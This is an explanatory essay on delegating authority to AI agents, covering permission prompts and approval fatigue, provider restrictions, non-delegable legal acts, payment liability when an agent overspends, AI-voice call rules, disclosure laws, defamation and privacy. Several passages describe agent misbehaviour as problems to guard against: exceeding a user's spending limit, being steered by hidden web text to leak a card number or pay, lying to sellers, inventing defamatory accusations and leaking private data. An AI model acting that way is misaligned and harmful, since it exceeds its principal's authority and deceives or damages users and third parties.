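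If the agent asks about only 10 actions, software has to choose them. Auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so I assume the software would include 89% of harmful actions in the 10. She is not yet tired, so she refuses 17% of the harmful actions she sees and stops 0.30 a day.

| What the agent asks about | Harmful actions she sees | Share she refuses | Harmful actions stopped | Time spent |
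|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 actions | 2 | 11% | 0.22 | 13 minutes |
| The 10 riskiest, with early-session attention | 1.78 | 17% | 0.30 | 80 seconds |
| The 10 riskiest, with closer reading | 1.78 | 60% | 1.07 | 80 seconds or more |
| 10 actions chosen at random | 0.2 | 17% | 0.03 | 80 seconds |

The times and the 60% come from Yan's study, in which people who had to approve or block every action spent about 8 seconds on each and blocked 60% of the excessive ones. That share may be too high here, because they had only 18 decisions to make and no other work to do.

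Cutting the prompts by 90% saves a lot of time, but on these numbers it hardly makes the user safer unless she also reads the remaining prompts more closely. Even if she reads them as closely as she does early in a session, 10 prompts are safer than 100 only if the software ranks at least about 65% of harmful actions in the top 10. An attacker would try to make a harmful action look routine, which would lower that share.

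About 8 of the 10 prompts would be for harmless actions. Blocking all 10 actions without asking her would stop 1.78 harmful ones a day, far more than she stops in any row of the table, but it would also block about 8 things she wanted done. So if the ranking is this good, the main reason to ask her is to let the harmless actions through. Claude Code's auto mode is a compromise between blocking and asking. It blocks first and lets the agent look for another way, but goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

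### Better prompts and learned preferences

Several designs are meant to let agents ask less often without losing the user's attention. One lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment from which it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. This approach works for code, but a shopping agent has to leave the sandbox to buy anything.

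Asking at the right time can also help. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants preferred to confirm steps during a task rather than everything at the end. For the coat, the useful time to ask is just before payment, when the agent has the total and the user can still say no.

Another design narrows what "always allow" means. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system called ConLeash, which applies that choice only within a boundary and asks again when the agent tries to go beyond it. "Always allow" for a coat shop could then cover only that shop and purchases of up to $200, so a careless click would do less harm. Of the 16 people in the test, 13 said they normally use "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. The sample is tiny, but the design has the advantage of not depending on people becoming more attentive.

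A more ambitious idea is to predict what the user would have answered. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. For 20 requests, participants chose whether the assistant should share each piece of data always, just this once, not this time or never. The researchers built a system that combines a person's earlier choices with those of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% of those where it was confident. With no history from the user, it was right 66.9% of the time, and one to four earlier queries improved that noticeably.

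An error rate of 15% is high for an agent that makes 100 such decisions a day. A more basic problem is that the system learns what people choose, which isn't always what they would want on reflection. Wu and colleagues included some requests for data that the task didn't need, and only 3% of participants never shared too much. When participants wrongly believed that unneeded data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. A system that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat those mistakes. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, so a program that approved everything would predict their answers with 97% accuracy without blocking any harmful action.

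For this reason, Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. It would be safer to use predictions only to refuse more often or to choose which questions to ask, and to let users see and undo what the system has learned. Michael and Roesner found two research systems that learn from users' choices but don't let users undo what was learned.

### What providers require whatever the user wants

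Agent providers don't leave all of this to the user. The two largest providers of browser agents with published settings draw the line in different places:

| | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT Work's cloud browser |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Automatic approval with a safety check, in the newer version | Asks before it uses each new website |
| Loosest setting | "Skip all approvals", with no automatic check | "Always allow" for every website |
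| Purchases | Never | A separate confirmation for each |
| Sensitive data | Explicit permission to enter it, and no handling of card or ID data | Users sign in to websites through a secure form |

The details for ChatGPT come from OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and from Notebookcheck, which reports that OpenAI marks "Always allow" as "not recommended". MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* stresses that these settings control only which sites the agent may visit, and that consequential actions need separate confirmation.

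So the coat buyer can't get what she wants from either product. Claude in Chrome won't buy the coat at any price, and ChatGPT will ask her before buying it, even if it costs $20. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's wallet handle purchases the same way as ChatGPT's browser. Anthropic also bars Claude in Chrome from creating accounts, trading, giving investment advice and permanently deleting files or messages in every mode.

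The advantage of a ban over a confirmation is that a tired user can't click it away. But a ban also stops her from doing something she has thought about and wants, and she may switch to an agent with looser rules. Claude Code's auto mode never approves its strictest category of action, sending code or secrets to outsiders, but a user who insists can leave auto mode or run the command herself. This seems a good arrangement for experts, who will notice that they are overriding something. It would work less well for shoppers if leaving the mode became another click they made without thinking.

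These rules change as the companies gain confidence. In February 2025 OpenAI's Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post columnist. AARP reports that Operator's successor asked before buying anything or sending an email, and that OpenAI had trained it to refuse bank transfers. By November 2026 OpenAI was giving its agents a wallet.

### What the law won't let anyone delegate

Some acts count only if the person does them herself, so no permission setting can delegate them to an agent. Under the Restatement of Agency, if an act can't be delegated, an agent's performance of it doesn't count as the principal's.

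Casting a ballot is the clearest example of something an agent can't do for its user, though it may compare candidates or remind her of the deadline. American federal law lets voters who are blind, disabled or unable to read choose someone to help them. Britain allows voting by proxy, but the proxy must be a person who is also eligible to vote in the election.

An oath is personal because the law punishes the person who swears to something she knows is false. Federal courts often accept a written declaration under penalty of perjury in place of an oath, but the person making it still has to sign it. An agent could draft the statement, but the person signing would have to read it, and people with prompt fatigue don't read what they're asked to approve.

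The law treats signing a will separately from deciding what it says. In England and most American states, someone else may sign for the person making the will, but only in her presence and at her direction. A general power of attorney doesn't normally let its holder write a will for her. There are exceptions. For example, the English Court of Protection can approve a will for someone who lacks mental capacity. The American e-commerce statutes, UETA and E-SIGN, don't authorize an agent to make a will either, because both exclude wills, although some states accept electronic wills under separate laws.

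Other rules protect the person affected by a decision. Suppose a landlord in the European Union has an agent sort through rental applications and reject most of them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires or that the applicant has explicitly agreed to, but even then the applicant can demand that a human step in. The landlord can't waive that right, because it belongs to the applicant. Article 22 doesn't apply when the coat buyer's agent turns down a seller's offer, because the GDPR doesn't cover purely personal activities.

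European data protection authorities require a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to actually consider it. The landlord therefore can't comply just by pressing "approve" on each rejection. Someone who approves 97% of prompts within seconds would have trouble showing that they meet this standard. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

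The United States has no general equivalent. California comes closest, with privacy rules that businesses must follow from January 2027. People will be able to opt out of automated technology that replaces human judgment in significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing and jobs. One of the exceptions covers businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer.

The law also requires a person, often a licensed professional, to take some steps. Since 2025, health insurers in California have not been allowed to let an AI system alone deny care as medically unnecessary; a physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. In federal court, a lawyer must sign each filing, or the party must sign it herself if she has no lawyer. She may let an agent write her complaint, but she is responsible for what it contains.

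Legislatures and regulators can change these limits. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews certain routine prescriptions, a decision that a licensed clinician normally makes.

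## Who pays when an agent overspends?

The coat buyer will probably complain to her bank before she argues with the shop, because the bank can put the $260 back in her account. The main issue for the bank is whether the payment was "unauthorised", a term American law defines differently for debit and credit cards. A debit card user probably bears the whole loss when her agent ignores a limit. A credit card user has a better chance of getting her money back, mainly because she can also dispute the goods.

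### Debit cards and bank transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards, prepaid cards and most electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. Regulation E sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on it. Under the U.S. Code (2021), a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

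If someone loses her card or a thief takes it, her liability depends on how soon she tells the bank. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* gives three steps:

- She can lose at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning about the loss or theft.
- She can lose up to $500 if she takes longer.
- If she still hasn't reported the problem 60 days after the bank sent the statement showing it, there is no cap on later transfers that a timely report would have prevented.

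In *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, Benton (2025) gives the example of a thief who steals a card on Monday. The owner notices that day but waits until Friday to tell the bank. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The owner loses $500, with $50 from Tuesday and $450 from Thursday. If the two amounts were swapped, she would lose only $150, because a prompt report couldn't have stopped the larger transfer.

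If no card has gone missing, a customer who reports an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement loses nothing. Benton adds that the bank can't increase her liability because she was careless, or by putting a clause in her account agreement. The bank also has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks. The bank typically has ten business days to reach a preliminary decision and 45 days to finish its investigation, according to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026).

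The coat buyer may not qualify for all this, even though her agent had no actual authority to spend $260. The Act makes an exception for transfers by a person the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies this exception even if that person does more than the consumer allowed. The consumer is then "fully liable", unless she had already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Someone who lends her brother a debit card for $200 of groceries therefore bears the whole loss if he spends $2,000.

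### Is an AI agent a "person"?

CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a person as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, so the coat buyer could argue that the exception doesn't apply because no "person" exceeded the authority she gave.

But the word "person" also appears in the main definition, under which a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiates it. If the software isn't a person and nobody else initiated the payment, the consumer presumably initiated it herself, using the software as a tool. Arguing that the software isn't a person would therefore avoid the exception, but she would lose the protection as well.

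So she has to point to someone else, most obviously the agent provider, an organisation whose servers sent the order. But if she typed her card number into the provider's app, she gave the provider the means of access, and the exception applies to it just as it does to the brother. The law firm Goodwin reaches the same result more directly in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, which treats it as largely settled that a user who hands her credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what follows until she tells the bank that the third party is no longer authorised.

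Her best argument may be that she never handed over the means of making this payment. In newer systems, the agent doesn't get her card number. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) describes Mastercard's Agentic Tokens, which tie a card credential to a particular agent, a range of merchants and a consent policy. She could say that the only access she gave anyone was a token limited to $200. The bank would answer that the commentary covers this situation, in which someone exceeds the authority given. If her bank had the $200 limit on file, she would have a decent reply, because the brother's bank had no way to know what his sister told him. That reply wouldn't help her if the limit was only in a chat window.

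The Consumer Bankers Association treats the issue as open and calls the exception a "trap" for people who share credentials with an agent. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* also says an overspend may count as authorised, but notes that no regulator has addressed the gap. Goodwin is probably right about the result, at least for a card stored with a provider, but "largely settled" seems too strong because nobody wrote the rule with software in mind.

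Banks and shops both benefit if the exception covers agents. Banks would otherwise have to refund the user, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that a card issuer can pass the cost of a refund on to the shop through a chargeback, unless the shop can show that the payment was properly authorised. The agent provider doesn't owe a refund under either reading, unless it acts as a payment company itself. According to CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), Regulation E also covers non-banks that issue a means of access and agree with the consumer to provide transfers. A provider that did both would have to investigate complaints, as a bank does.

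### Credit cards

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z cover credit cards. Under CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use of a card is unauthorised if the person using it has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. The cardholder is then liable for at most $50. The cardholder is liable for nothing if someone without authority orders online using only the details printed on the card, because the issuer hasn't provided a way to identify who is using it.

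State law determines whether the agent had apparent authority, and the payment was probably authorised unless the order showed the coat buyer's $200 limit. The issuer would cite a comment that makes cardholders liable when a family member or coworker exceeds the authority given. But that comment is headed "Implied or apparent authority", so it seems to apply only when the shop has no reason to suspect a limit.

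CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* also lets her dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Her written notice has to reach the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. She doesn't have to contact the shop first, and she can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, which can take up to 90 days. With a debit card, she couldn't withhold payment because the money would already have left her account.

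If she refuses the parcel, she can argue that she didn't accept the coat, but she might not win. The CFPB's example is a buyer who refuses goods because they don't comply with the contract, but this shop sent exactly the coat her agent ordered. Goodwin still thinks the rule gives consumers more room to back out of agents' purchases, and warns shops that customers who merely dislike the agent's choice will be tempted to use it. If she wears the coat, she has almost certainly accepted it, and the rule doesn't cover complaints about the quality of accepted goods.

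Regulation Z also lets her raise against the issuer most of the claims and defences she has against the shop. For example, she could argue that the shop knew about her limit. This right covers only the part of the price she hasn't yet paid, and she must first try to settle with the shop. The purchase must exceed $50 and normally have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. State law determines where an online purchase takes place.

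### What the coat costs her

The table shows her loss under the rules on unauthorised payments if she reports the purchase promptly, doesn't keep the coat, and can't get a refund from the shop.

| Who made the payment, in law? | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent provider, to which she gave her card | $260 | $260, or at most $50 if the shop saw her limit and the agent therefore had no apparent authority |
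| The buyer herself, using software as a tool | $260 | $260 |
| Someone to whom she never gave the card | $0 | At most $50, and usually $0 for an online order |

If she used a credit card and successfully disputed the goods, her loss would fall to zero in every row. The debit card rules don't provide a similar dispute for a coat that arrived as ordered.

She complains about $60, but that figure appears nowhere in the table. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* points out that Regulation E treats a payment as either authorised by the consumer or not. It has no category for a payment made by an agent that was supposed to buy something cheap but bought something expensive.

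### Telling the bank about the limit

A recorded limit is more likely to help the debit card user if the bank receives it before the purchase. She could argue that a signed $200 mandate gave the bank notice that her agent had no authority to spend $260. The bank would reply that the exception ends only when she withdraws the agent's authority, and that a mandate grants authority instead.

Regulation E also requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers, even if they were authorised. If her bank had agreed to check payments against the mandate and let $260 through anyway, she could ask for a correction on that ground. Both arguments are reasonable but untested.

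Businesses have a clearer rule for wire transfers and other commercial payment orders, which Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs. As Goodwin explains, a business and its bank can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. A payment then generally binds the business, even if nobody authorised it, as long as the bank acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written instruction from the customer restricting which orders it may accept. If a company had told its bank in writing to reject its agent's transfers above $200 and the bank sent one anyway, the company would have a good claim for a refund, provided that the bank had time to act and the instruction didn't conflict with their agreement. Oddly, this gives a company's recorded limit firmer legal backing than a consumer's.

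For a consumer, the safest limit is one that makes any payment exceeding it fail. If she gives the agent a prepaid card with $200 on it, the agent should be unable to buy the $260 coat, however a court interprets the word "person". Limits built into payment tokens can do the same. According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol rejects a purchase outside the consumer's parameters before the payment is authorised.

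### If someone tricks the agent

A payment is unauthorised under Regulation E if the person who made it got the card from the consumer by fraud. According to the National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act*, this can apply even if the consumer handed over access voluntarily. Someone who types her card number into a fake shopping agent should therefore get her money back.

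She should also be protected if hidden text on a web page makes a genuine agent reveal her card number and a thief then uses it, because she never gave the thief access.

Her case is harder if the hidden text makes the agent itself pay for something worthless. The provider got her card honestly, so the bank can argue that this is like any other case of an agent exceeding its authority. A credit card gives her more protection here, because the Regulation Z commentary also treats a payment as unauthorised if someone "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, and the attacker arguably did.

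### What the card networks have decided

The major card networks promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised payments, which is more generous than the $50 limit in the statutes. But this promise doesn't protect the coat buyer if her agent's purchase counts as authorised.

Visa's new framework for agent payments addresses that point. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates its release to 18 April. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes the rules as making the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Under that wording, the coat buyer must pay the $260 even if everyone agrees that her limit was $200.

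The buyer's limit matters more in a dispute with her agent provider. Goodwin reports that Visa requires providers to register, authenticate the user's instructions and enforce controls that match what the user delegated. A provider that let a $260 purchase through would seem to have failed to enforce those controls. Visa could fine it, but the buyer would still have to bring her own claim, such as one for breach of contract. Her explicit limit would make that claim easier than most against a provider. In a harder example from Goodwin, an agent follows every instruction but books a connecting flight that leaves the traveller one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags.

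Visa's clause can't override Regulation E, because a bank can't use a contract to increase a consumer's liability. If a court decided that an agent's overspending was unauthorised, the user would keep her statutory protection.

American Express has taken the opposite approach. It has committed to covering erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. tianpan.co adds that these agents receive payment credentials only after the cardholder has authenticated herself. A $260 purchase against a recorded $200 limit looks like a clear error, so this promise could reduce the coat buyer's loss to zero. Its value to other users depends on what American Express counts as an error, which may not include buying a coat that the user simply dislikes.

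In April, Mastercard's public transaction rules still didn't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons. Mastercard's *Agentic Commerce* promises that agents will act within the cardholder's permissions and limits, and offers support with disputes. That promise doesn't settle who pays if the product fails.

Proving the overspend could also be awkward. TinyFish found that the public dispute guides of Visa and Mastercard have no code for agent purchases and no field for the contents of a mandate. Even a user with a perfect record of her spending limit may have to file her complaint under a category meant for stolen cards or missing parcels.

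None of these rules helps if the agent pays in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an agent pay a website this way, and the payment settles immediately with no right to a chargeback. FBT Gibbons thinks Regulation E doesn't apply to such payments either, while the Consumer Bankers Association treats this as uncertain. The association also expects some agents to choose these systems because they are cheaper. A user who limits how much her agent can spend should probably also limit which payment methods it can use.

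### What banks and Congress have proposed

The Consumer Bankers Association based its white paper on a two-day meeting in autumn 2025 with banks, card networks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. It concluded that immediate changes to the law were unlikely and might be unnecessary. It suggested that the industry consider private network rules that would bind developers and merchants as well as banks.

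People at the meeting also suggested other measures:

- States could license agent providers and require surety bonds to cover consumers' losses. Critics worried about the burden on startups, since money transmitters can spend $1 million and two years getting licensed in 49 states.
- Users could dispute an agent's decision and see the data behind it, as they can with a credit report. This could be too slow for agents that make many purchases.
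- Congress could ban kickbacks from merchants to agent providers, as it has for referrals in home sales.
- A standards body could certify agents, and payment networks could refuse those that fail.

The bond would help the coat buyer most directly, because it would set aside money for losses like hers. The kickback ban addresses why an agent might pick the more expensive coat, but it wouldn't get anyone a refund. Private rules would be quicker than either, but Visa's and American Express's already assign the same loss to different parties. Leaving the statute alone also suits the association's members, who would have to pay refunds first if Congress closed the gap.

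Congress has discussed the problem without getting much further. In June 2026, Representative Bill Foster asked what happens when a payment goes wrong because an agent did something unauthorised, and whether Congress should act. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, replied that regulators and Congress should carefully consider the implications, including who counts as the consumer (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026), but she didn't say who should pay.

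The CFPB has come closest to addressing this question, in an August 2025 notice on access to financial data. In it, the bureau asks who may act as a consumer's representative and whether that representative should owe the consumer a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty. FBT Gibbons notes that an answer would affect which agents can see the consumer's bank data but wouldn't settle who pays when an agent overspends. Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes, found that as of November 2026 no law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom had been written for purchases by agents.

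### Why Europe is more likely to stop the payment

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The payer must provide at least two of three things: something she knows, something she has, and something she is (Pinsent Masons). Typical examples are a password, a phone and a fingerprint. For an online purchase, the authentication must also be tied to the amount and the payee, so an approval for €200 can't be used for a €260 coat.

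Worldpay warns that these rules, as written, can block an agent's purchase. That would help the coat buyer, because either she would see the €260 total and could refuse it, or the payment would fail.

If the payment goes through anyway, PSD2 treats it as authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the payer has up to 13 months to report it. She may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone misused a lost or stolen card. She bears nothing if the bank didn't require strong authentication, unless she acted fraudulently. The directive has no direct equivalent of the American exception for people who hand over their card. But a user who is grossly negligent with her security details can bear the whole loss, and a bank might argue that giving an agent her password and letting it read her security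 codes was grossly negligent.

A recorded limit has a clearer legal basis in Europe. PSD2 expressly allows a payer and her bank to agree on spending limits for a card or other payment instrument. If they had agreed on a limit of €200, the bank would struggle to argue that she had consented to €260.

She may even get a refund for a payment she did authorise. PSD2 gives her eight weeks to ask for one if the payment went through the seller, her authorisation didn't specify the exact amount, and the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. These conditions fit payments by an agent with permission to spend "up to €200" well. The bank could answer that the agent specified the exact amount at checkout, so a court would have to decide whether the relevant authorisation was her instruction or the agent's final click.

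British rules on authentication and refunds are similar. Britain also makes banks reimburse many consumers who are tricked by a fraudster into sending a bank transfer. A post on Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2026) argues that this protection fits badly when the fraudster tricks an AI agent instead. The payment may still be legally authorised even though the consumer made no judgment at the time, and concepts such as reasonable care assume human behaviour.

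The EU is replacing most of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025, but PSD2 still governs payments in December 2026. The agreed changes deal largely with fraud, such as requiring banks to refund customers who pay a fraudster posing as their bank. That would protect the coat buyer if a caller posing as her bank tricked her into sending €260, but not if her agent ignored her limit.

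## What may an agent say on a user's behalf, and to whom?

The coat buyer can decide how much of the $200 she lets her agent spend to risk, because it is her own money. But a phone call or message from the agent takes up someone else's time and can harm that person's privacy or reputation. Much of the law on calls and messages protects the recipient, and the user can't waive that protection. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because a bank can return $260 but the agent can't take back an address it has given a seller.

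### Whose consent does an AI call need?

The main American statute on automated calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). Its text in the U.S. Code (2011) requires "any person" who calls certain lines with an autodialer "or an artificial or prerecorded voice" to have the called party's prior consent, except in an emergency. "Any person" includes a consumer whose agent makes a single call, although Congress was thinking mainly of telemarketers.

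In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial", so calls that use them need the prior express consent of the person who receives them (FCC, 2024). The coat buyer's permission to her agent doesn't count, because she isn't the one receiving the call. The law firm HWG (2024) notes that the FCC refused to exempt technology said to be equivalent to a live agent, so it doesn't matter how well the agent converses. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), the rule applies even if a live person is controlling the artificial voice.

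The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) is narrower, treating a call with a cloned voice as a robocall only if the caller also used an autodialer, which generates phone numbers randomly or in sequence. That seems wrong, because the Act covers calls that use either an autodialer or an artificial voice. A court could still disagree with the FCC that a cloned voice is "artificial", since the Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial courts needn't follow the agency's reading of the Act. But the word naturally describes a synthetic voice.

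The Act protects only some phone lines, which govinfo, the federal government's publishing site, lists:

- emergency lines, such as 911 and those of hospitals and fire stations
- patients' and guests' rooms in hospitals, care homes and similar places
- mobile phones, and any service that charges the called party for the call
- home phones, if the caller uses an artificial or recorded voice

An ordinary business landline isn't on the list, so this Act doesn't require anyone's consent for the coat buyer's agent to phone a restaurant's landline and book a table. The agent does need consent to call a food truck owner who takes bookings on a mobile phone. The owner has arguably given it by advertising the number for bookings, since the FCC has long treated people who knowingly give out a number as agreeing to calls on it. That argument is weaker if the agent calls about something else.

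Read literally, the Act could cover toll-free customer service lines because the business pays for the call, although Congress was presumably worried about people paying for unwanted calls.

The table compares a business calling a consumer's mobile phone with a consumer's agent calling a restaurant.

| | A shop's AI voice calls a consumer about a sale | A consumer's AI voice calls a restaurant to book a table |
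|---|---|---|
| Consent | The consumer must have agreed in writing | The agent needs none for an ordinary landline, and needs the owner's for a mobile phone |
| Do Not Call Registry | The shop can't call a listed number without written consent or an existing relationship | The registry doesn't apply, because the agent isn't selling anything |
| Start of the call | The shop must identify itself | The agent must identify whoever is responsible for the call, probably its user |
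| Opting out | The shop must offer an automated way to opt out during the call | A booking call needs no automated opt-out |

The recipient of an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. It isn't clear whether the coat buyer or her agent provider would have to pay. In a 2015 ruling on phone apps, the FCC asked who had taken the steps to send the message. It held one app's maker responsible because the app texted people without being told to. It didn't hold another app's maker responsible, because the user chose the recipients and decided to send the message. By that test, someone who tells her agent to call a particular restaurant looks like the caller. A provider is at greater risk if its agent decides by itself to phone thirty coat shops.

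California and about ten other states generally require everyone on a confidential call to agree before anyone records it. In those states, an agent that saves the audio for its user would need the other person's permission, even if the user has allowed the recording.

Written messages are much less restricted than calls that use an artificial voice. The rule on artificial voices doesn't apply to them, and the TCPA's consent rule for texts depends on the use of an autodialer, which an agent isn't using when it writes to one seller about a coat.

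People who have agreed to automated calls can also withdraw their consent. The FCC's draft order of September 2026 described the right to grant and revoke consent as fundamental. The final rules took effect on 25 November. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026), callers may now designate a single way to opt out, such as replying "stop", if they disclose it clearly. If a user's agent instead replies with a paragraph asking the company to stop contacting her, the company may be entitled to ignore it.

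In September the FCC also sought comment on a petition from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to allow political calls with AI voices to mobile phones without prior consent. Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reported that consumer groups fear a surge of misleading calls. According to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), the request is limited to noncommercial political calls, so it wouldn't cover a shopping agent's calls.

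### Must the agent say that it is a machine?

No general federal rule requires callers to disclose that they are using AI. The FCC's proposed rule, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (August 2024), would have made callers disclose an AI voice at the start of each call, so that people could avoid calls with a higher risk of fraud. Its definition covered any outgoing call with an AI-generated voice, so a consumer's agent calling to book a table would also have had to comply.

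Some consumer advocates thought this went too far. EPIC, a privacy group, and other organisations argued that many AI calls didn't need the extra disclosure, but they supported specific consent for some of them.

The proposal has stalled. Comments closed in October 2024, and the August edition of the FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) lists it as a long-term action with the next step "undetermined". The QUIET Act, a House bill, would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of May 2026, the current Congress had held no hearings specifically on robocalls.

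The FCC already requires callers to identify themselves. An artificial-voice message must usually begin with the name of the person or business responsible for the call, and it must include a phone number other than that of the machine that placed it. So an agent may be able to phone a shop without disclosing that it is software, but it can't keep its user anonymous.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The coat buyer's agent could break this law by posing as a student with only $150 to spend, but not merely by failing to mention that it is software. Clearly disclosing that it is a bot avoids liability. The law defines a bot as an automated account whose posts mostly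 don't come from a person, so an agent that occasionally writes from the buyer's own email account may not count as one.

Other state laws mostly protect consumers from businesses. In Utah, a business must disclose its use of generative AI if a consumer clearly asks. Maine prohibits businesses from using chatbots in ways that could lead a reasonable consumer to believe they are dealing with a human, unless the business tells them they are not. Both laws can help the coat buyer when she writes to a shop, but they don't protect a shop that gets a message from her agent.

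Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people to make clear, by the first interaction, that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also requires AI-generated text and audio to be marked so that software can detect it. This separate duty applied to new systems from the same date and to older ones from 2 December 2026.

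The user can't waive the first duty. It also protects a private seller on a second-hand site, whom the Utah and Maine laws wouldn't protect from another consumer's agent. The duty doesn't arise if only the shop's software reads the message, because no person is interacting with the agent.

### What the user may have to answer for

An agent that discloses it is software can still make false statements. Suppose the coat buyer's agent falsely tells a seller that another shop has offered the same coat for $150, and the seller matches the price. Under ordinary American contract law, the seller can usually cancel the sale if the false statement was material and the seller reasonably relied on it, even if nobody meant to deceive.

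Damages for fraud are harder to get because they require knowledge or recklessness. The seller would probably have to show that the buyer knew about the lie or had told the agent to say whatever got the price down. Negligence is easier to prove against someone who set up an agent carelessly, and it was the basis of the ruling against Air Canada over its chatbot.

An agent can also defame someone, for example by telling a marketplace that an honest seller sells counterfeits. In the United States, a private individual who sues for defamation generally must prove a false statement of fact and at least negligence. A user might be negligent if she knew that her agent invented accusations and still let it send messages without review.

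The provider may have a better defence against its own user than against the person defamed. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI over an embezzlement allegation that ChatGPT had invented about him. The journalist who received the allegation had seen warnings about errors and didn't believe it. The marketplace that receives an agent's email may not have seen such a warning.

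An agent can also harm its user by disclosing a true fact. If the buyer has signed a confidentiality agreement with her employer, she may be in breach when her agent mentions a secret project to a seller, even though she never approved the message. Telling the agent the secret may itself be a problem. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that legal privilege didn't protect a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude about his case, partly because he had no reasonable expectation that they were confidential.

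Messages to the agent can matter as much as messages from it. Under agency law, telling a human agent something within the agent's job generally counts as telling the principal. Under UETA, the model law on electronic contracts, a message is received once it reaches a system that the recipient designated or uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, even if no person knows it has arrived. This rule applies whether or not software can legally be an agent.

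If a seller tells a buyer's agent that a coat is non-returnable, the buyer may count as having received that notice even if the agent never passed it on. A deadline in the seller's message could therefore expire before she hears of it, although ratification would require her to have actually known about the notice.

### Do agents keep private information where it belongs?

Privacy researchers often use a standard called contextual integrity, developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this standard, information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her illness with a specialist but not with her landlord. Under the coat buyer's instruction, her agent may likewise share her address for a delivery but not in a negotiation.

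*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models follow such norms when they act. The researchers turned examples of sensitive information flows into short stories, then into simulated tasks in which an agent with access to private material had to write a message. Even with instructions to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 25.68% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 38.69%. The models did much better when the researchers asked them whether sharing the information would be acceptable. An agent may therefore put an address in an email even if it can correctly explain why it shouldn't reveal it.

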